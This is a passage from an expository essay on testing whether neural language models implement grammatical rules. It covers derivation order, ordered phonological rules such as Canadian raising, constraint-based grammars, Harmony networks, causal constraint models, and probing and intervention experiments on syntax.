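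The choice of derivation order affects what the model predicts. Suppose we copy L5 from "the keys near the doors stick" into the derivation of the toy sentence, and take all later choices from the toy sentence. In the leftmost derivation, the copied line is "the keys PP VP[pl]". The number of the second noun is still open, so the toy sentence's later choices make it singular, and the result is "the keys near the door stick". In the rightmost derivation, the copied line is "NP[pl] P D N[pl] stick", which already makes the second noun plural, so the result is "the keys near the doors stick". Both results are grammatical, and the grammar gives no reason to expect one over the other.

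Fixing the order of derivation steps also reintroduces the parser, because choosing an order amounts to choosing how to parse. A top-down parser follows the leftmost derivation, and a shift-reduce parser follows the rightmost derivation in reverse. For a context-free grammar, this order is all that a derivation adds to the tree.

### Counting steps in people

The number of steps, however, is the same in every order. In the 1960s, psychologists tested whether people need more time for sentences with longer derivations. This hypothesis, the *derivational theory of complexity*, goes back to Chomsky and George Miller. It relied on the transformational grammar of the time, in which transformations turn a *deep structure* into the *surface structure*, the sentence as people say it. In the deep structure of "the Messiah was sung by John", for example, "the Messiah" is the object of "sing", as it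 is in "John sang the Messiah".

Berwick and Weinberg reduce the theory to three assumptions: listeners recover both the deep and the surface structure that the grammar assigns, each operation in the grammar has a matching operation in the parser, and the parser performs these operations one at a time, each taking one unit of time. A passive sentence requires one more transformation than its active counterpart, so it should take longer to understand.

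Early experiments supported this. The extra time for a sentence that was both negative and passive even seemed to be about the sum of the extra times for each. In 1966, Dan Slobin showed people pictures and asked whether a sentence described them correctly. Passives took longer than actives only if they were *reversible*, meaning that either participant could plausibly have done the action, as in "John was loved by Mary". "The cookies were smelled by John" is not reversible, because cookies can't smell anything, and passives like it took no longer than actives. Both kinds of passive have the same syntax and the same number of transformations, so the transformation could not explain the difference.

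Many psychologists took this as the end of the theory, although the result is open to doubt. Kenneth Forster and Ilmar Olbrei asked people to judge whether sentences were intelligible and grammatical, and found that passives did take longer than actives. Once they controlled for plausibility, reversibility made no difference.

Berwick and Weinberg take no side on the data. They object to inferring from equal times that no transformation took place, because that inference depends on the assumption that the parser does one thing at a time. They describe a parser, adapted from a design by Mitchell Marcus, that can inspect a few neighbouring words and phrases at once. When it recognises a passive verb, it attaches the verb to the surface structure and, in the same step, moves the displaced noun phrase to the object position in the deep structure, so the transformation adds no time.

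Reversible passives still take longer on this account. In "the eggplant was kissed", the parser can use the fact that an eggplant is unlikely to kiss anyone, so it keeps the phrase ready for the object position. In "the boy was kissed", it first makes "the boy" the deep subject and then has to retrieve it, which takes an extra step. If the parser couldn't use such facts, all passives would need the extra step, which would match Forster and Olbrei's results. So the same transformational grammar can fit either set of results.

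This flexibility makes the theory a weaker test of grammars, but some predictions remain. Combining two operations into one works for passives because the displaced phrase is never far from the verb. In questions such as "what did John sing?", any number of clauses can separate the question word from its verb, so Berwick and Weinberg expect processing time to grow with that distance.

For neural networks, time is an even poorer guide, since a standard transformer puts every word through the same number of layers. Experimenters can look for the individual lines instead, but parallel computation gets in the way here too. If one layer applies two rules at once, no state of the network corresponds to the line between them, and an alignment with all eleven steps fails. At the extreme, a network could rewrite every category in a line simultaneously:

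```
S
NP VP
NP PP sticks
D N P NP sticks
the key near D N sticks
the key near the door sticks
```

This takes five rounds and requires no decision about order, so it is perhaps the most natural version of the proposal for the toy grammar, though the grammar does not require this version.

### Rules whose order matters

The proposal is more promising in phonology, the study of sound patterns, where changing the order of two rules can change the outcome. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Phonology* (2026) defines ordered rules so that each rule applies to the output of the rule immediately before it, which already makes them a causal chain.

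The standard example comes from Canadian English. Many Canadians start the vowel of "write" higher in the mouth than the vowel of "ride". The raised vowel, ʌi, occurs before voiceless consonants such as t, k and f, and the low vowel, ai, elsewhere. Canadians also pronounce both t and d as a *flap*, a quick tap of the tongue written ɾ, between a stressed and an unstressed vowel. "Writer" and "rider" therefore have the same consonant in the middle, but speakers still pronounce them with different vowels. Two ordered rules explain this:

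```
                             writer      rider
Underlying form              raitər      raidər
Raising (before voiceless)   rʌitər      raidər
Flapping (t or d to ɾ)       rʌiɾər      raiɾər
```

The *underlying form* is the form a speaker is assumed to have stored. If flapping came first, both words would contain a flap by the time raising could apply. A flap is voiced, so neither vowel would rise and the words would sound the same. Idsardi recounts in *Canadian Raising, Opacity and Rephonemicization* that Martin Joos described two groups of Canadian speakers in 1942, one with the raised vowel in the second half of "typewriter" and one with the low vowel. Jack Chambers later derived the two pronunciations from the same pair of rules in opposite orders. Researchers have since disputed whether the second group exists.

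Linguists call the raised vowel in "writer" *opaque*, because the voiceless consonant that explains it is missing from the pronunciation. The intermediate stage, rʌitər, contains both.

For a causal model, we need a variable for the vowel and one for the consonant at each stage:

```
V0, C0  =   the stored vowel and consonant

V1  :=  ʌi if V0 is ai and C0 is voiceless, otherwise V0
C1  :=  C0

V2  :=  V1
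C2  :=  ɾ if C1 is t or d in a flapping position, otherwise C1
```

In the derivation of "writer", setting C0 to d makes the consonant voiced before raising. The vowel stays low, the d becomes a flap, and the output is raiɾər, or "rider". Setting C1 to d instead makes the consonant voiced after raising. The vowel has already risen, and the d becomes a flap just as the t would have, so the output is still "writer".

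An unchanged output is weak evidence, because changing an irrelevant part of the network would also leave the output the same. The word "write" gives a clearer test, since its consonant is not in a flapping position. Setting C0 to d turns it into "ride", but setting C1 to d gives rʌid, with a raised vowel before a voiced d, a combination the rules never produce without an intervention.

### Analyses without an intermediate stage

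The same pronunciations also follow from a single step. The vowel could depend directly on the stored consonant, and the flap could too:

```
V  :=  ʌi if V0 is ai and C0 is voiceless, otherwise V0
C  :=  ɾ if C0 is t or d in a flapping position, otherwise C0
```

Idsardi finds an early version of this idea in Zellig Harris's 1951 work. *Modeling the Acquisition of Phonological Interactions* (Prickett and Jarosz, 2021) describes a modern version, in which constraints refer to the stored form and the pronounced form at once. Since this analysis gives the same output as the ordered rules for every word, only an intervention inside the system can distinguish them.

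One suitable base input is "riser", whose consonant z is voiced and never becomes a flap. As the source we can use "write", whose consonant is t at every stage. Copying the t into "riser" has a different effect at each stage:

| Where t replaces z | Output | Available in the one-step analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored form | rʌiɾər ("writer") | yes |
| After raising, before flapping | raiɾər ("rider") | no |
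| Pronounced form | raitər (neither word) | yes |

The ordered rules predict that there is a place in the network where inserting a t turns "riser" into "rider". The one-step analysis allows such a place but doesn't require one. A network could spread the single step over several layers and happen to determine the vowel before the flap. It could also determine the flap first, in which case inserting a t between the two would produce "riser" with a raised vowel, which the ordered rules exclude.

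Pater (2014), in *Canadian raising with language-specific weighted constraints*, proposes another one-step analysis, in which speakers store the raised vowel itself in words like "title". The grammar selects the pronunciation with the lowest total penalty. The penalties are 4 for a low vowel before a voiceless consonant, 2 for a raised vowel anywhere, 2 for a low vowel before a flap, and 1 for changing the height of the stored vowel. In "title", the stored vowel stays raised because keeping it gives a penalty of 2, while lowering it gives 2 + 1 = 3. In "tidal", the stored vowel stays low because keeping it gives a penalty of 2, while raising it gives 3. Before k, as in "psych", a stored low vowel is raised because keeping it gives a penalty of 4, while raising it gives 3.

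Pater's analysis and the ordered rules predict different results even for the first intervention. In Pater's analysis, if "mitre" is stored with a raised vowel, replacing its stored t with d doesn't lower the vowel, because the consonant still becomes a flap and the penalties that apply before a flap preserve the stored height. Under the ordered rules, the same change lowers the vowel. An experimenter could therefore test Pater's account without finding an intermediate stage.

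Nazarov and Pater (2017), in *Learning opacity in Stratal Maximum Entropy Grammar*, tested whether a learner that sees only stored and pronounced forms can learn an intermediate stage between them. Their learner had two weighted-constraint grammars, with the output of the first as the input to the second. Given just "mitre" and "cider", it learned the opaque pattern in 51 of 100 runs, and the pattern in which both words have a low vowel in all 100. When the data also included "life", with a raised vowel, and "lie for", where the vowel stays low because the f belongs to the next word, it learned the two patterns in 92 and 93 runs, respectively. A learner can therefore infer an intermediate stage from its effects, at least if it sees evidence for each rule separately and has two stages built in, which a neural network does not.

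### Linguistic rules as templates

Geiger and colleagues mentioned linguistics as a natural source of candidate causal models when they introduced their method. Salhan and Voudouris (2025) develop this suggestion for phonology and morphology, the study of word structure, in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper that proposes experiments but reports no results. Its premise is that researchers can choose almost any alignment map, which makes their causal claims hard to reproduce or refute. Salhan and Voudouris want to allow only maps that fit known linguistic rules, and then test whether the part of the network aligned with a rule is necessary and sufficient for that rule's effect.

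One of their examples is a rule by which n becomes ŋ (the last sound of "sing") before g. The stored form sen+ge is pronounced seŋge, whereas sen+de keeps its n. If a network has a feature for this rule, switching it off for sen+ge should give senge, and switching it on for sen+de should give seŋde. The approach is attractive mainly because it makes exact predictions that could easily fail.

Salhan and Voudouris hope that such tests will also reveal the order of rules, but switching single rules on and off is often not enough. In "writer", switching off raising gives raiɾər and switching off flapping gives rʌitər, whether the rules are ordered or apply in one step. The test works better if the first rule creates the conditions for the second. Prickett and Jarosz give an invented example with the stored form ise. One rule makes the second vowel match the height of the first, giving isi, and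 another turns s into ʃ (the "sh" sound) before i, giving iʃi. If the second rule operates on the output of the first, switching off the first should also stop the second, giving ise. A network that had learned to produce ʃ directly from the stored form might give iʃe instead.

### What experiments on networks have found

No published experiment seems to have tested two ordered phonological rules by intervening inside a network. The closest one concerns a single process. When Finnish speakers add the genitive ending -n, they often weaken the last p, t or k of the stem, so that "pappi" (priest) becomes "papin". In *Do RNN States Encode Abstract Phonological Processes?*, Silfverberg, Tyers and colleagues (2021) trained ten recurrent networks to form genitives from words read letter by letter. They then looked for units especially active where a consonant changed and multiplied those units'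 activity by factors as low as −25.

In one network, this prevented the change in more than half of the outputs. In another it prevented only about 7 percent, and in a third it had almost no effect. Scaling five random units did very little. Eight of the ten networks had at least one unit that responded significantly to the process for all three consonants, but the network with the strongest effect was not among them. So a unit's statistical association with a rule did not reliably predict its causal role. Scaling by −25 also pushes activity far outside its normal range, and it produced more garbled outputs. An interchange intervention would avoid such extreme values by using activity from another word.

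Behavioural studies show that networks can learn individual rules very well. Muradoğlu and Hulden (2023), in *Do transformer models do phonology like a linguist?*, trained transformers on 29 processes in an artificial language, and the models learned all of them. In one of these processes, haplology, a speaker drops one of two identical neighbouring syllables, so that "tatasa" becomes "tasa". A transformer did this correctly for 94 percent of unseen words with repeated syllables. But it was right only about 1 percent of the time on words with two such repetitions, which the training data did not include. Typically it shortened the first pair and left the second, turning "fufuejaja" into "fuejaja" instead of "fueja". A derivation would apply the rule again to its own output, but the transformer seems to have learned only a mapping for a single application.

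Prickett and Jarosz also report an earlier experiment by Prickett in which people learned artificial languages with two interacting rules. On words where both rules mattered, people did better with transparent interactions than with opaque ones, and a neural network had similar biases. This similarity doesn't show whether either the people or the network used an intermediate stage.

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) tested edits that replace one sound in a network's internal state with another. The edits succeeded 72 percent of the time when the replacement was random, but 87 percent when every sequence of three sounds in the result also occurred in real training words. This suggests a practical difficulty for testing rule order. The most informative tests create forms that the language lacks, such as rʌid, so these tests may fail because the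 form is unfamiliar, even if the network does use ordered rules.

Outside phonology, *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) directly tests whether language models compute in stages. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave models two-step tasks, such as finding the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word. They decoded the states at each layer into words to see whether the result of the first step appeared before the answer. In a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, it did for opposites. Between "bogus" and "auténtico", for example, "authentic" would appear. But when the model gave the birth year of a film's director, no trace of the director appeared, even though the model could name the director when asked. An intervention experiment supported these findings.

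About 82 percent of the examples showed either a strong trace of an intermediate result or almost none, so the model seems to solve the tasks in two distinct ways. Which one it used had little to do with whether its answer was correct. It tended to skip the intermediate result on tasks where a fixed shift in the space of word representations takes the input close to the answer. Because a model can translate a word and then find its opposite, or do these steps in the reverse order, Khandelwal and Pavlick counted either intermediate result as evidence of stages.

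The finding concerns factual questions rather than grammar, but it makes it risky to assume that a network has a variable for each stage just because a task divides into stages. Whether it has one may differ between rules within the same network, and perhaps between words. For example, a network could compute "writer" in two stages but memorise "mitre".

### All the stages in no order

Much of this difficulty disappears on the formalist reading that Phillips and Lewis describe, which relates the stages to one another without ordering them in time. For "writer", a network would have to represent raitər, rʌitər and rʌiɾər, but it could do so in a single layer or in any sequence. A network that recognises speech might start from the pronounced form and infer from the raised vowel that the stored consonant is t. A formalist could accept this network even though it reverses the direction of the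 raising rule, in which the consonant determines the vowel.

For the toy grammar, a network would satisfy this reading by representing the tree, which already contains all 113 lines that the different orders can produce. A network could still fail to satisfy it by lacking a stage. If it went straight from raitər to rʌiɾər, as Llama 3 apparently goes straight from a film to a year, it would lack rʌitər, and this would count against the formalist as much as the literalist. Finding all three forms with a probe would not be quite enough, because they must also stand in the relation that the rules describe. The formalist reading requires that relation to hold but doesn't determine which forms should change when an experimenter alters one of them.

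## Reading the grammar as constraints on representations

A grammar can also list conditions that a finished structure must meet, without describing how to build it. Pullum and Scholz (2001), in *On the Distinction between Model-Theoretic and Generative-Enumerative Syntactic Frameworks*, call such grammars *model-theoretic*. They grew out of model theory, the part of logic that studies which statements are true in which structures, while ordinary generative grammars grew out of the part that studies proofs.

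Pullum (2020), in *Theorizing about the Syntax of Human Language*, reduces the idea to three principles. A grammar consists of constraints, each of which is true or false of any expression. The constraints have no order. A structure is well formed if and only if it satisfies all of them. One of his example constraints for English is that every prepositional phrase has a preposition as its head.

The toy grammar is easy to convert, because a tree is well formed under a context-free grammar whenever each node and its children match a rule. The conditions on number become two constraints:

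```
Clause agreement    In every S, the NP and the VP have the same number.
Phrase agreement    Every NP has the same number as its head.
```

The head of "the key" is the noun "key", and the head of "the key near the door" is the smaller phrase "the key". Further constraints list the parts each category can have and the grammatical number of each word.

Together the constraints allow the same trees as the rules did, but they also apply to structures that the grammar excludes. The rules assign no tree to "the keys near the door sticks". With constraints, we can give it a tree and see what is wrong. The words fix the noun as plural and the verb as singular, which leaves the two noun phrases in the subject. Three ways of labelling them break only one constraint:

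| "the keys" | "the keys near the door" | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| plural | plural | Clause agreement |
| plural | singular | Phrase agreement, in the larger noun phrase |
| singular | singular | Phrase agreement, in the smaller noun phrase |

Pullum counts this as an advantage because linguists can then explain why a sentence is bad and rank bad sentences by their number of violations. Constraints can also conflict. In "Either Richard or I ___ usually there", none of "am", "is" and "are" sounds right, which Pullum explains by saying that no choice satisfies every constraint on agreement. Moot (2023), in *Do model-theoretic grammars have fundamental advantages over proof-theoretic grammars?*, asks whether such differences are fundamental. Constraints are practical for causal testing because researchers can examine them one at a time, without a parser or an order of steps. Researchers still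 need an alignment map to specify which network states count as a plural noun phrase.

### Three claims of increasing strength

At its weakest, the claim that a network's representations satisfy clause agreement means that the grammatical number we decode for the subject matches the one we decode for the verb when the network reads ordinary sentences. This is easy to achieve because subjects and verbs nearly always agree in ordinary text. Two decoders that only identify the words "key" and "sticks" will produce matching results even if nothing in the network relates the two words.

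Agreement between the decoders is more informative if it is higher than their accuracy would predict. If each decoder is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of sentences. If they agreed in 99 percent, their errors would have to be correlated, either because the network keeps the two numbers consistent or because both decoders are reading the same information. Ungrammatical inputs such as "the keys sticks" help distinguish these possibilities, because a decoder that reads the verb should output singular.

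A stronger claim is that the network uses the decoded structure. If it does, changing the network's representation of the subject from singular to plural should make "stick" more likely and "sticks" less likely.

The strongest claim is that when an experimenter intervenes on one part, other parts adjust until the constraint holds again. A network can use both numbers without doing this. In the recognition model of the toy grammar, for example, changing one number switches the verdict to "no" but leaves the two numbers mismatched. Clause agreement has no direction, so a network that fully maintained it would adjust the verb when the subject was changed, and vice versa.

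### What a single pass allows

Most current language models can't do the second of these. In a *feedforward* computation, each state depends only on states computed before it, so a change can affect only later states. In a left-to-right transformer, changing the subject's number at "door" can alter the expected verb, but changing the verb's number at "sticks" can't alter anything at "door" or "key". This follows from the architecture, so a failed attempt to change the subject through the verb is not evidence about what the network has learned.

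Models that predict a hidden word from both sides are more flexible, but a change in one layer can still affect only higher layers. For example, changing the verb's number in layer 3 can affect the subject's representation in layer 4, but not in layer 3. Such a model would then have one mechanism from the verb to the subject and perhaps another from the subject to the verb.

For a single pass, the strongest claim therefore has to be weakened. It can still require that clause agreement hold among all the states downstream of the intervention. For instance, if a later word's state encodes the numbers of both the subject and the verb, they should match. For predicting the next word left to right, this weaker claim gives the same result as a directed model in which the verb takes its number from the subject.

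### Networks that settle

In an older type of network, units influence one another in both directions and keep updating until nothing changes. Paul Smolensky, Géraldine Legendre and their colleagues based a theory of grammar on such networks. Its central quantity is *Harmony*, which measures how well the parts of a state fit together:

```
H  =  Σ w_ij a_i a_j
```

The sum runs over all pairs of units. The activities of units i and j are `a_i` and `a_j`, and `w_ij` is the weight of the connection between them, which is the same in both directions. A positive weight rewards the two units for being active together, and a negative weight penalises them for it.

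For "the keys stick", three units are enough, one each for the number of the noun, the noun phrase and the verb phrase. Let each unit be +1 for plural and −1 for singular, with a weight of 1 for phrase agreement and 2 for clause agreement:

```
H  =  1 × N × NP  +  2 × NP × VP
```

| N | NP | VP | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural | plural | plural | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| plural | singular | singular | −1 + 2 = 1 |
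| plural | plural | singular | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| plural | singular | plural | −1 − 2 = −3 |

The four states with a singular noun mirror these and have the same scores. Only the all-plural and all-singular states reach the maximum score of 3, and they are the only two of the eight that the grammar allows. The grammar thus describes the best-scoring states, but not how the network reaches them.

To get there, the network picks one unit at a time, adds up its neighbours' values multiplied by the weights, and sets the unit to +1 if the sum is positive and to −1 if it is negative. Such an update never lowers Harmony. Suppose all three units start as plural, and we then set the verb phrase to singular and hold it there. The noun phrase now receives 1 − 2 = −1 and becomes singular, and then the noun does too. The change has spread from the verb to the subject, turning "the keys stick" into "the key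 sticks".

If we set the noun phrase to singular instead, the noun and the verb phrase both become singular too. None of the three directed models of the toy grammar changed both.

However, the result depends on the weights as well as the grammar. If we swap the weights, so that phrase agreement has weight 2 and clause agreement has weight 1, the same two states are still best. But when we hold the verb phrase at singular, the noun phrase receives 2 − 1 = 1 and stays plural. The network gets stuck at "the keys sticks" with a Harmony of 1, although a better state is available. Two networks can therefore have the same grammar, in the sense of having the same best states, and still respond differently to the same intervention.

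### Harmony for whole trees

Smolensky shows in *Harmonic Grammars for Formal Languages* that the same idea works for every context-free language. The difficulty is that each term in the Harmony function concerns only two parts of a structure. In the toy grammar, an S can have a plural noun phrase on its left or a singular verb phrase on its right, but not both. If we check only pairs of parent and child, "the keys sticks" passes. Smolensky therefore inserts a node below each phrase to record which rule built it. The node for the plural version of the S rule accepts only plural children, so checking it against each child separately is enough.

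Every node then carries a penalty equal to the number of neighbours it should have in a complete tree, and every legal link between parent and child earns 2 points, which cancels one point of penalty at each end. For "the keys stick", the sum is:

```
5 categories (S, NP, VP, D, N)        5 × −2  =  −10
2 extra nodes (below S and NP)        2 × −3  =   −6
3 words                               3 × −1  =   −3
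9 legal links                         9 × +2  =  +18
S at the root                                     +1
                                      Harmony =    0
```

Every legal tree scores 0, and every other tree scores below 0. Whichever of the obvious labels we choose, replacing "stick" with "sticks" makes one link illegal and lowers the score to −2. Harmony can therefore measure how far a structure is from being grammatical, like Pullum's count of violations.

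A scoring function doesn't guarantee that a network will find the best tree. *Harmony Networks Do Not Work* (Gourley, 1995) showed that the networks proposed at the time settled into many states that are not valid parse trees. Hale and Smolensky later designed a network that provably works for sentences up to a chosen length, described in *A Parser for Harmonic Context-Free Grammars*. The network has a unit for every possible chart item, such as "words 1 to 2 form a singular noun phrase", and units for the ways of building each item. The units for the words stay fixed, and all the others start switched on. The network then updates these other units in random order, and those without enough support from their neighbours switch off.

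The units that stay on make up all the correct parses of the sentence. With the toy grammar, the network would switch off the unit for "the door sticks" as a sentence inside "the key near the door sticks", because no larger phrase supports it, whereas CKY keeps it. Units switch off from the bottom up, although nothing in the network controls the order. Hale and Smolensky describe the Harmonic Grammar as a declarative theory of competence and the network as a simple theory of performance that incorporates it.

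In this network, the constraints can also be restored without restoring the analysis of the sentence. Suppose the network has settled on "the key sticks", and we switch off the unit for "the key" once without holding it off. If that unit is the next to update, its neighbours switch it back on. If a neighbour updates first, it switches off because it has lost its support, more units follow, and the network rejects the sentence. In both cases, every phrase whose unit is still on has the parts it needs, so the constraints hold again, but the network still has an analysis of the sentence only in the first case.

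Smolensky and Legendre set out the full theory in *The Harmonic Mind* (2006). Pater (2009) notes in a review of the book that the theory has not fully connected networks to grammar. Researchers have implemented grammars with weighted constraints in networks, including one for Berber syllables. However, the theory's preferred grammars rank constraints strictly, so that no number of violations of lower-ranked constraints outweighs one violation of a higher-ranked constraint, and it is hard to build a network guaranteed to respect this ranking. A more basic limitation is that people designed these networks to fit a grammar, whereas the question about language models is what they have learned.

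### Interventions on constraints

To compare a settling network with a grammar by causal abstraction, we need a high-level model that contains constraints and still gives interventions a definite meaning. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) develops such models for systems at equilibrium. In an ordinary causal model, each equation belongs to one variable, and intervening on that variable removes the equation. In a *causal constraints model*, an equation need not belong to any variable, and it comes with a list of the interventions under which it still holds.

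In one of their examples, supply equals demand. This constraint still applies if someone fixes the supply or the demand, but not if someone fixes the price. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure and temperature of a gas in a fixed volume, applies under every intervention. An ordinary causal model would need to include the law twice, once as a mechanism for pressure and once as a mechanism for temperature. If an experimenter then set both to incompatible values, both mechanisms would disappear and the model would describe a gas that breaks the law. In the causal constraints model, the law still applies, so this intervention has no solution.

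Blom and colleagues also prove that ordinary causal models are sometimes insufficient. In a basic enzyme reaction, the final concentrations can depend on the initial ones, and no ordinary model of the four final concentrations gives the right result for every intervention. Similarly, the final state of a settling network can depend on its initial state.

Clause agreement supplies the equation NP = VP but not the list of interventions. There are several reasonable lists:

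| NP = VP stays in force | Fix NP at singular | Fix VP at singular | Fix NP at singular and VP at plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| unless VP is fixed | VP becomes singular | nothing follows for NP | possible |
| unless both are fixed | VP becomes singular | NP becomes singular | possible |
| always | VP becomes singular | NP becomes singular | no solution |

The top row is the directed mechanism VP := NP, written as a constraint. Blom and colleagues show that ordinary causal models can be rewritten in this way. The middle row fits the three-unit network with the stronger weight on clause agreement. The bottom row represents agreement as a law like the gas law.

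The grammar doesn't determine which row is right. This is a milder form of the old problem that a grammar has no causal direction. We no longer have to give every equation a direction, but we do have to state when each one holds.

Treating agreement as a law is too strong for the verb as the network reads it, though it may look most faithful to a constraint-based grammar. A network that reads "the keys sticks" has to represent a plural subject and a singular verb, if only to register the mistake. If we left all such states out of the alignment map, the law would hold because of how we chose the map, whatever the network did. The law is more plausible for the verb that the network expects after "the keys".

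The condition for causal abstraction would also need a change. It assumes that running the high-level model gives exactly one state, whereas a model with constraints may allow several states or none. A natural replacement is to require that the network's translated state be one of the solutions:

```
τ(Run(L_i))  is in  Solutions(H_ω(i))
```

This version of the test is easier to pass if the constraints are weak. The three grammatical numbers in "the keys stick" can take eight combinations. Clause agreement alone allows four of them, and adding phrase agreement leaves two. With no constraints, every network would pass, so passing is more informative when the constraints exclude more combinations.

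### Distances in place of steps

To find out whether trained networks contain whole structures, researchers have mostly used the *structural probe*, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. It suits the constraint reading because it looks for relations among all the words at once and ignores the order in which a network computes them. The probe works with *dependency trees*, which link words directly instead of grouping them into phrases. In "the key near the door sticks", one common analysis has these links:

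```
sticks – key      key – the       key – door
door – near       door – the
```

"Key" is one link from "sticks", although it is four positions away. "Door" is right beside "sticks" but two links away. The probe is a matrix B, and the distance it assigns to two words u and v is

```
d(u, v)  =  ‖ B(h_u − h_v) ‖²
```

where `h_u` and `h_v` are the words' states in some layer of the network. Researchers fit B on parsed text so that these distances approximate the number of links. If it works on new sentences, one can recover much of a sentence's tree from the distances.

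This supports only the weakest of the three claims, that one can decode suitable structures. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, asked whether success in decoding them at least predicts how well models handle syntax. They fitted three kinds of syntactic probe to 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, then tested the models on 67 sets of 1,000 *minimal pairs*. Each pair contains an acceptable sentence and a slightly altered, unacceptable version, and a model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable one.

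Across the 32 models, none of the three probes significantly predicted overall accuracy on the pairs. When Agarwal and colleagues looked at 13 grammatical phenomena separately, they found a significant relationship for only one, the agreement of words like "himself" with what they refer to. This may be a coincidence, because a control probe that captured similarities of word meaning, not syntax, also significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, though the two should be unrelated.

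They also looked at the link that matters most for each pair, such as the link between a subject and its verb, in four difficult test sets. In three of them, for most models, whether the probe found the link matched whether the model got the pair right in only about 40 to 60 percent of cases, roughly as often as two coin tosses match.

The result shows that a good probe score is a poor substitute for testing whether a model uses the information. It doesn't show that the models ignore syntactic structure. All of them might represent the structure well enough for these sentences and fail for other reasons, and Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on any model. They mention an earlier study by Mycal Tucker and colleagues that did intervene, by editing representations to remove information a probe had found. The edits changed behaviour predictably in some cases, but not reliably across models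 or probes.

### A distance that shrinks and a distance that grows

In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) combined structural probes with an intervention to find out whether networks represent more syntax than dependency trees contain. They took their hypothesis from *phase theory*, a part of Chomsky's later work in which a derivation builds a sentence in stages called phases. Once a phase is complete, later operations cannot reach most of what is inside it, so a question word that moves to the front of a sentence has to stop at the edge of each phase on the way.

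They constructed 1,000 sets of three questions, such as:

- What did she see him eat? (bare)
- What did she expect him to eat? (infinitival)
- What did she think he ate? (finite)

On their analysis, "what" crosses one phase boundary in the bare question, two in the infinitival one and three in the finite one. But in all three, "what" is two dependency links from the pronoun, and the pronoun is one link from "eat" or "ate". In a check with an automatic parser, the pronoun–verb distance was constant in 98.8 percent of the sets. The distance from "what" to the pronoun was constant in 79.4 percent and varied by one link in the rest.

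Chen and Chin fitted structural probes to every layer of 13 language models from four families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used ordinary parsed text for the fitting and then applied the probes unchanged to their questions. If the probes measured only the number of links, the three types of question should give the same distances. They did not:

| Compared with the bare question | "What" to pronoun | Pronoun to lower verb |
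|---|---|---|
| Infinitival | larger in 10 of 13 models | larger in all 13 |
| Finite | larger in all 13 | smaller in all 13 |

The changes in pronoun–verb distance appeared at most layers in every model. They were modest, typically 0.1 to 0.3 on a baseline of about 2 to 3.

Phase theory is about derivations and makes no prediction about distances in a network, so Chen and Chin add the assumption that words inside the same completed phase have more similar representations, which they call *phase-internal cohesion*. In "him to eat", a phase boundary separates the pronoun from the verb, which should increase the distance between them. "He ate" has the same boundary, but the whole lower clause is also a phase containing both words, which should reduce the distance. On their account, the reduction outweighs the increase. But the theory doesn't specify the relative size of the two effects, so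 it could also have accommodated a net increase.

They then ran an interchange intervention. In an early layer, they replaced the state of "expect" in an infinitival question with the state of a verb like "think" from a finite question, and let the network process the rest of the question. They also did the reverse. The words of the question stay the same, so any change in the distances must come from the verb's representation. If that representation encodes the type of clause the verb takes, inserting "think" should increase the distance from "what" to the pronoun and reduce the distance from the pronoun to the lower verb. Inserting "expect" should do the opposite.

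All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. If the signs were random, we would expect fewer than one such model on average, or about three if the two directions of the swap always mirrored each other. In three more models, one direction of the swap worked as predicted. Most of the changes were between 0.2 and 0.6. Swapping in another verb of the same type had smaller effects with no consistent sign.

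The five exceptions follow no obvious pattern. In Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the distance from "what" changed in the wrong direction whichever way the swap was made. In Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, inserting a verb like "think" increased the pronoun–verb distance instead of reducing it. The scoring was somewhat generous, because for each model Chen and Chin counted the largest significant change in a band of up to three layers around the layer where the original effect was strongest.

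### Do the distances show phases?

Several simpler explanations fail. The number of words between the pronoun and the verb can explain why "him to eat" has a larger distance than "him eat", but not why "he ate" has a smaller distance than both. Nor would "he ate" have the smallest distance if more syntactic structure always meant more distance. Agreement between "he" and a tensed verb could explain the original difference, but not any effect of the swap, which leaves the pronoun and the lower verb unchanged.

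To rule out differences in meaning between verbs like "think" and verbs like "want", Chen and Chin also compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?". The infinitival question had the larger pronoun–verb distance in all 13 models, but the extra word "to" would also be expected to increase the distance. The stronger evidence was that finite clauses fell below the bare baseline, but with "expect" the typical finite distance was slightly above the baseline in four models. Chen and Chin suggest that "expect" is a less typical verb for finite clauses.

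Another possible explanation is that the probes learned a different analysis of the sentence from Chen and Chin's. Chen and Chin treat "him" in "expect him to eat" as the subject of "eat". Universal Dependencies, the annotation scheme of the text on which they fitted the probes, usually treats it as the object of "expect". They acknowledge that this kind of analysis would make the pronoun–verb distance larger, but rely on the automatic parser's output, in which the distance is constant. The parser has its own annotation scheme, however, which may not match the analysis the probes learned.

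The state of "what" matters here too. These models read from left to right, so the state of the first word is the same in all three questions and can't encode which verb "what" belongs to. Suppose the probe in effect links "what" to the nearer verb, as in "What did she expect?". The distances would then be:

```
                      "what" to pronoun              pronoun to lower verb
expect him to eat     what – expect – him     (2)    him – expect – eat   (2)
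think he ate          what – think – ate – he (3)    he – ate             (1)
```

The finite question has the larger distance in one column and the smaller distance in the other, as in the experiment. Swapping the verbs' states should also move the two distances in opposite directions, because "expect" can take the pronoun as its object and "think" normally can't. The additional effect of "to" would explain the difference between infinitival and bare questions. This explanation is a conjecture, but it requires only ordinary dependency links, not phases. A probe that identifies the word each pronoun depends on, like one of the three that Agarwal and colleagues used, could test it directly.

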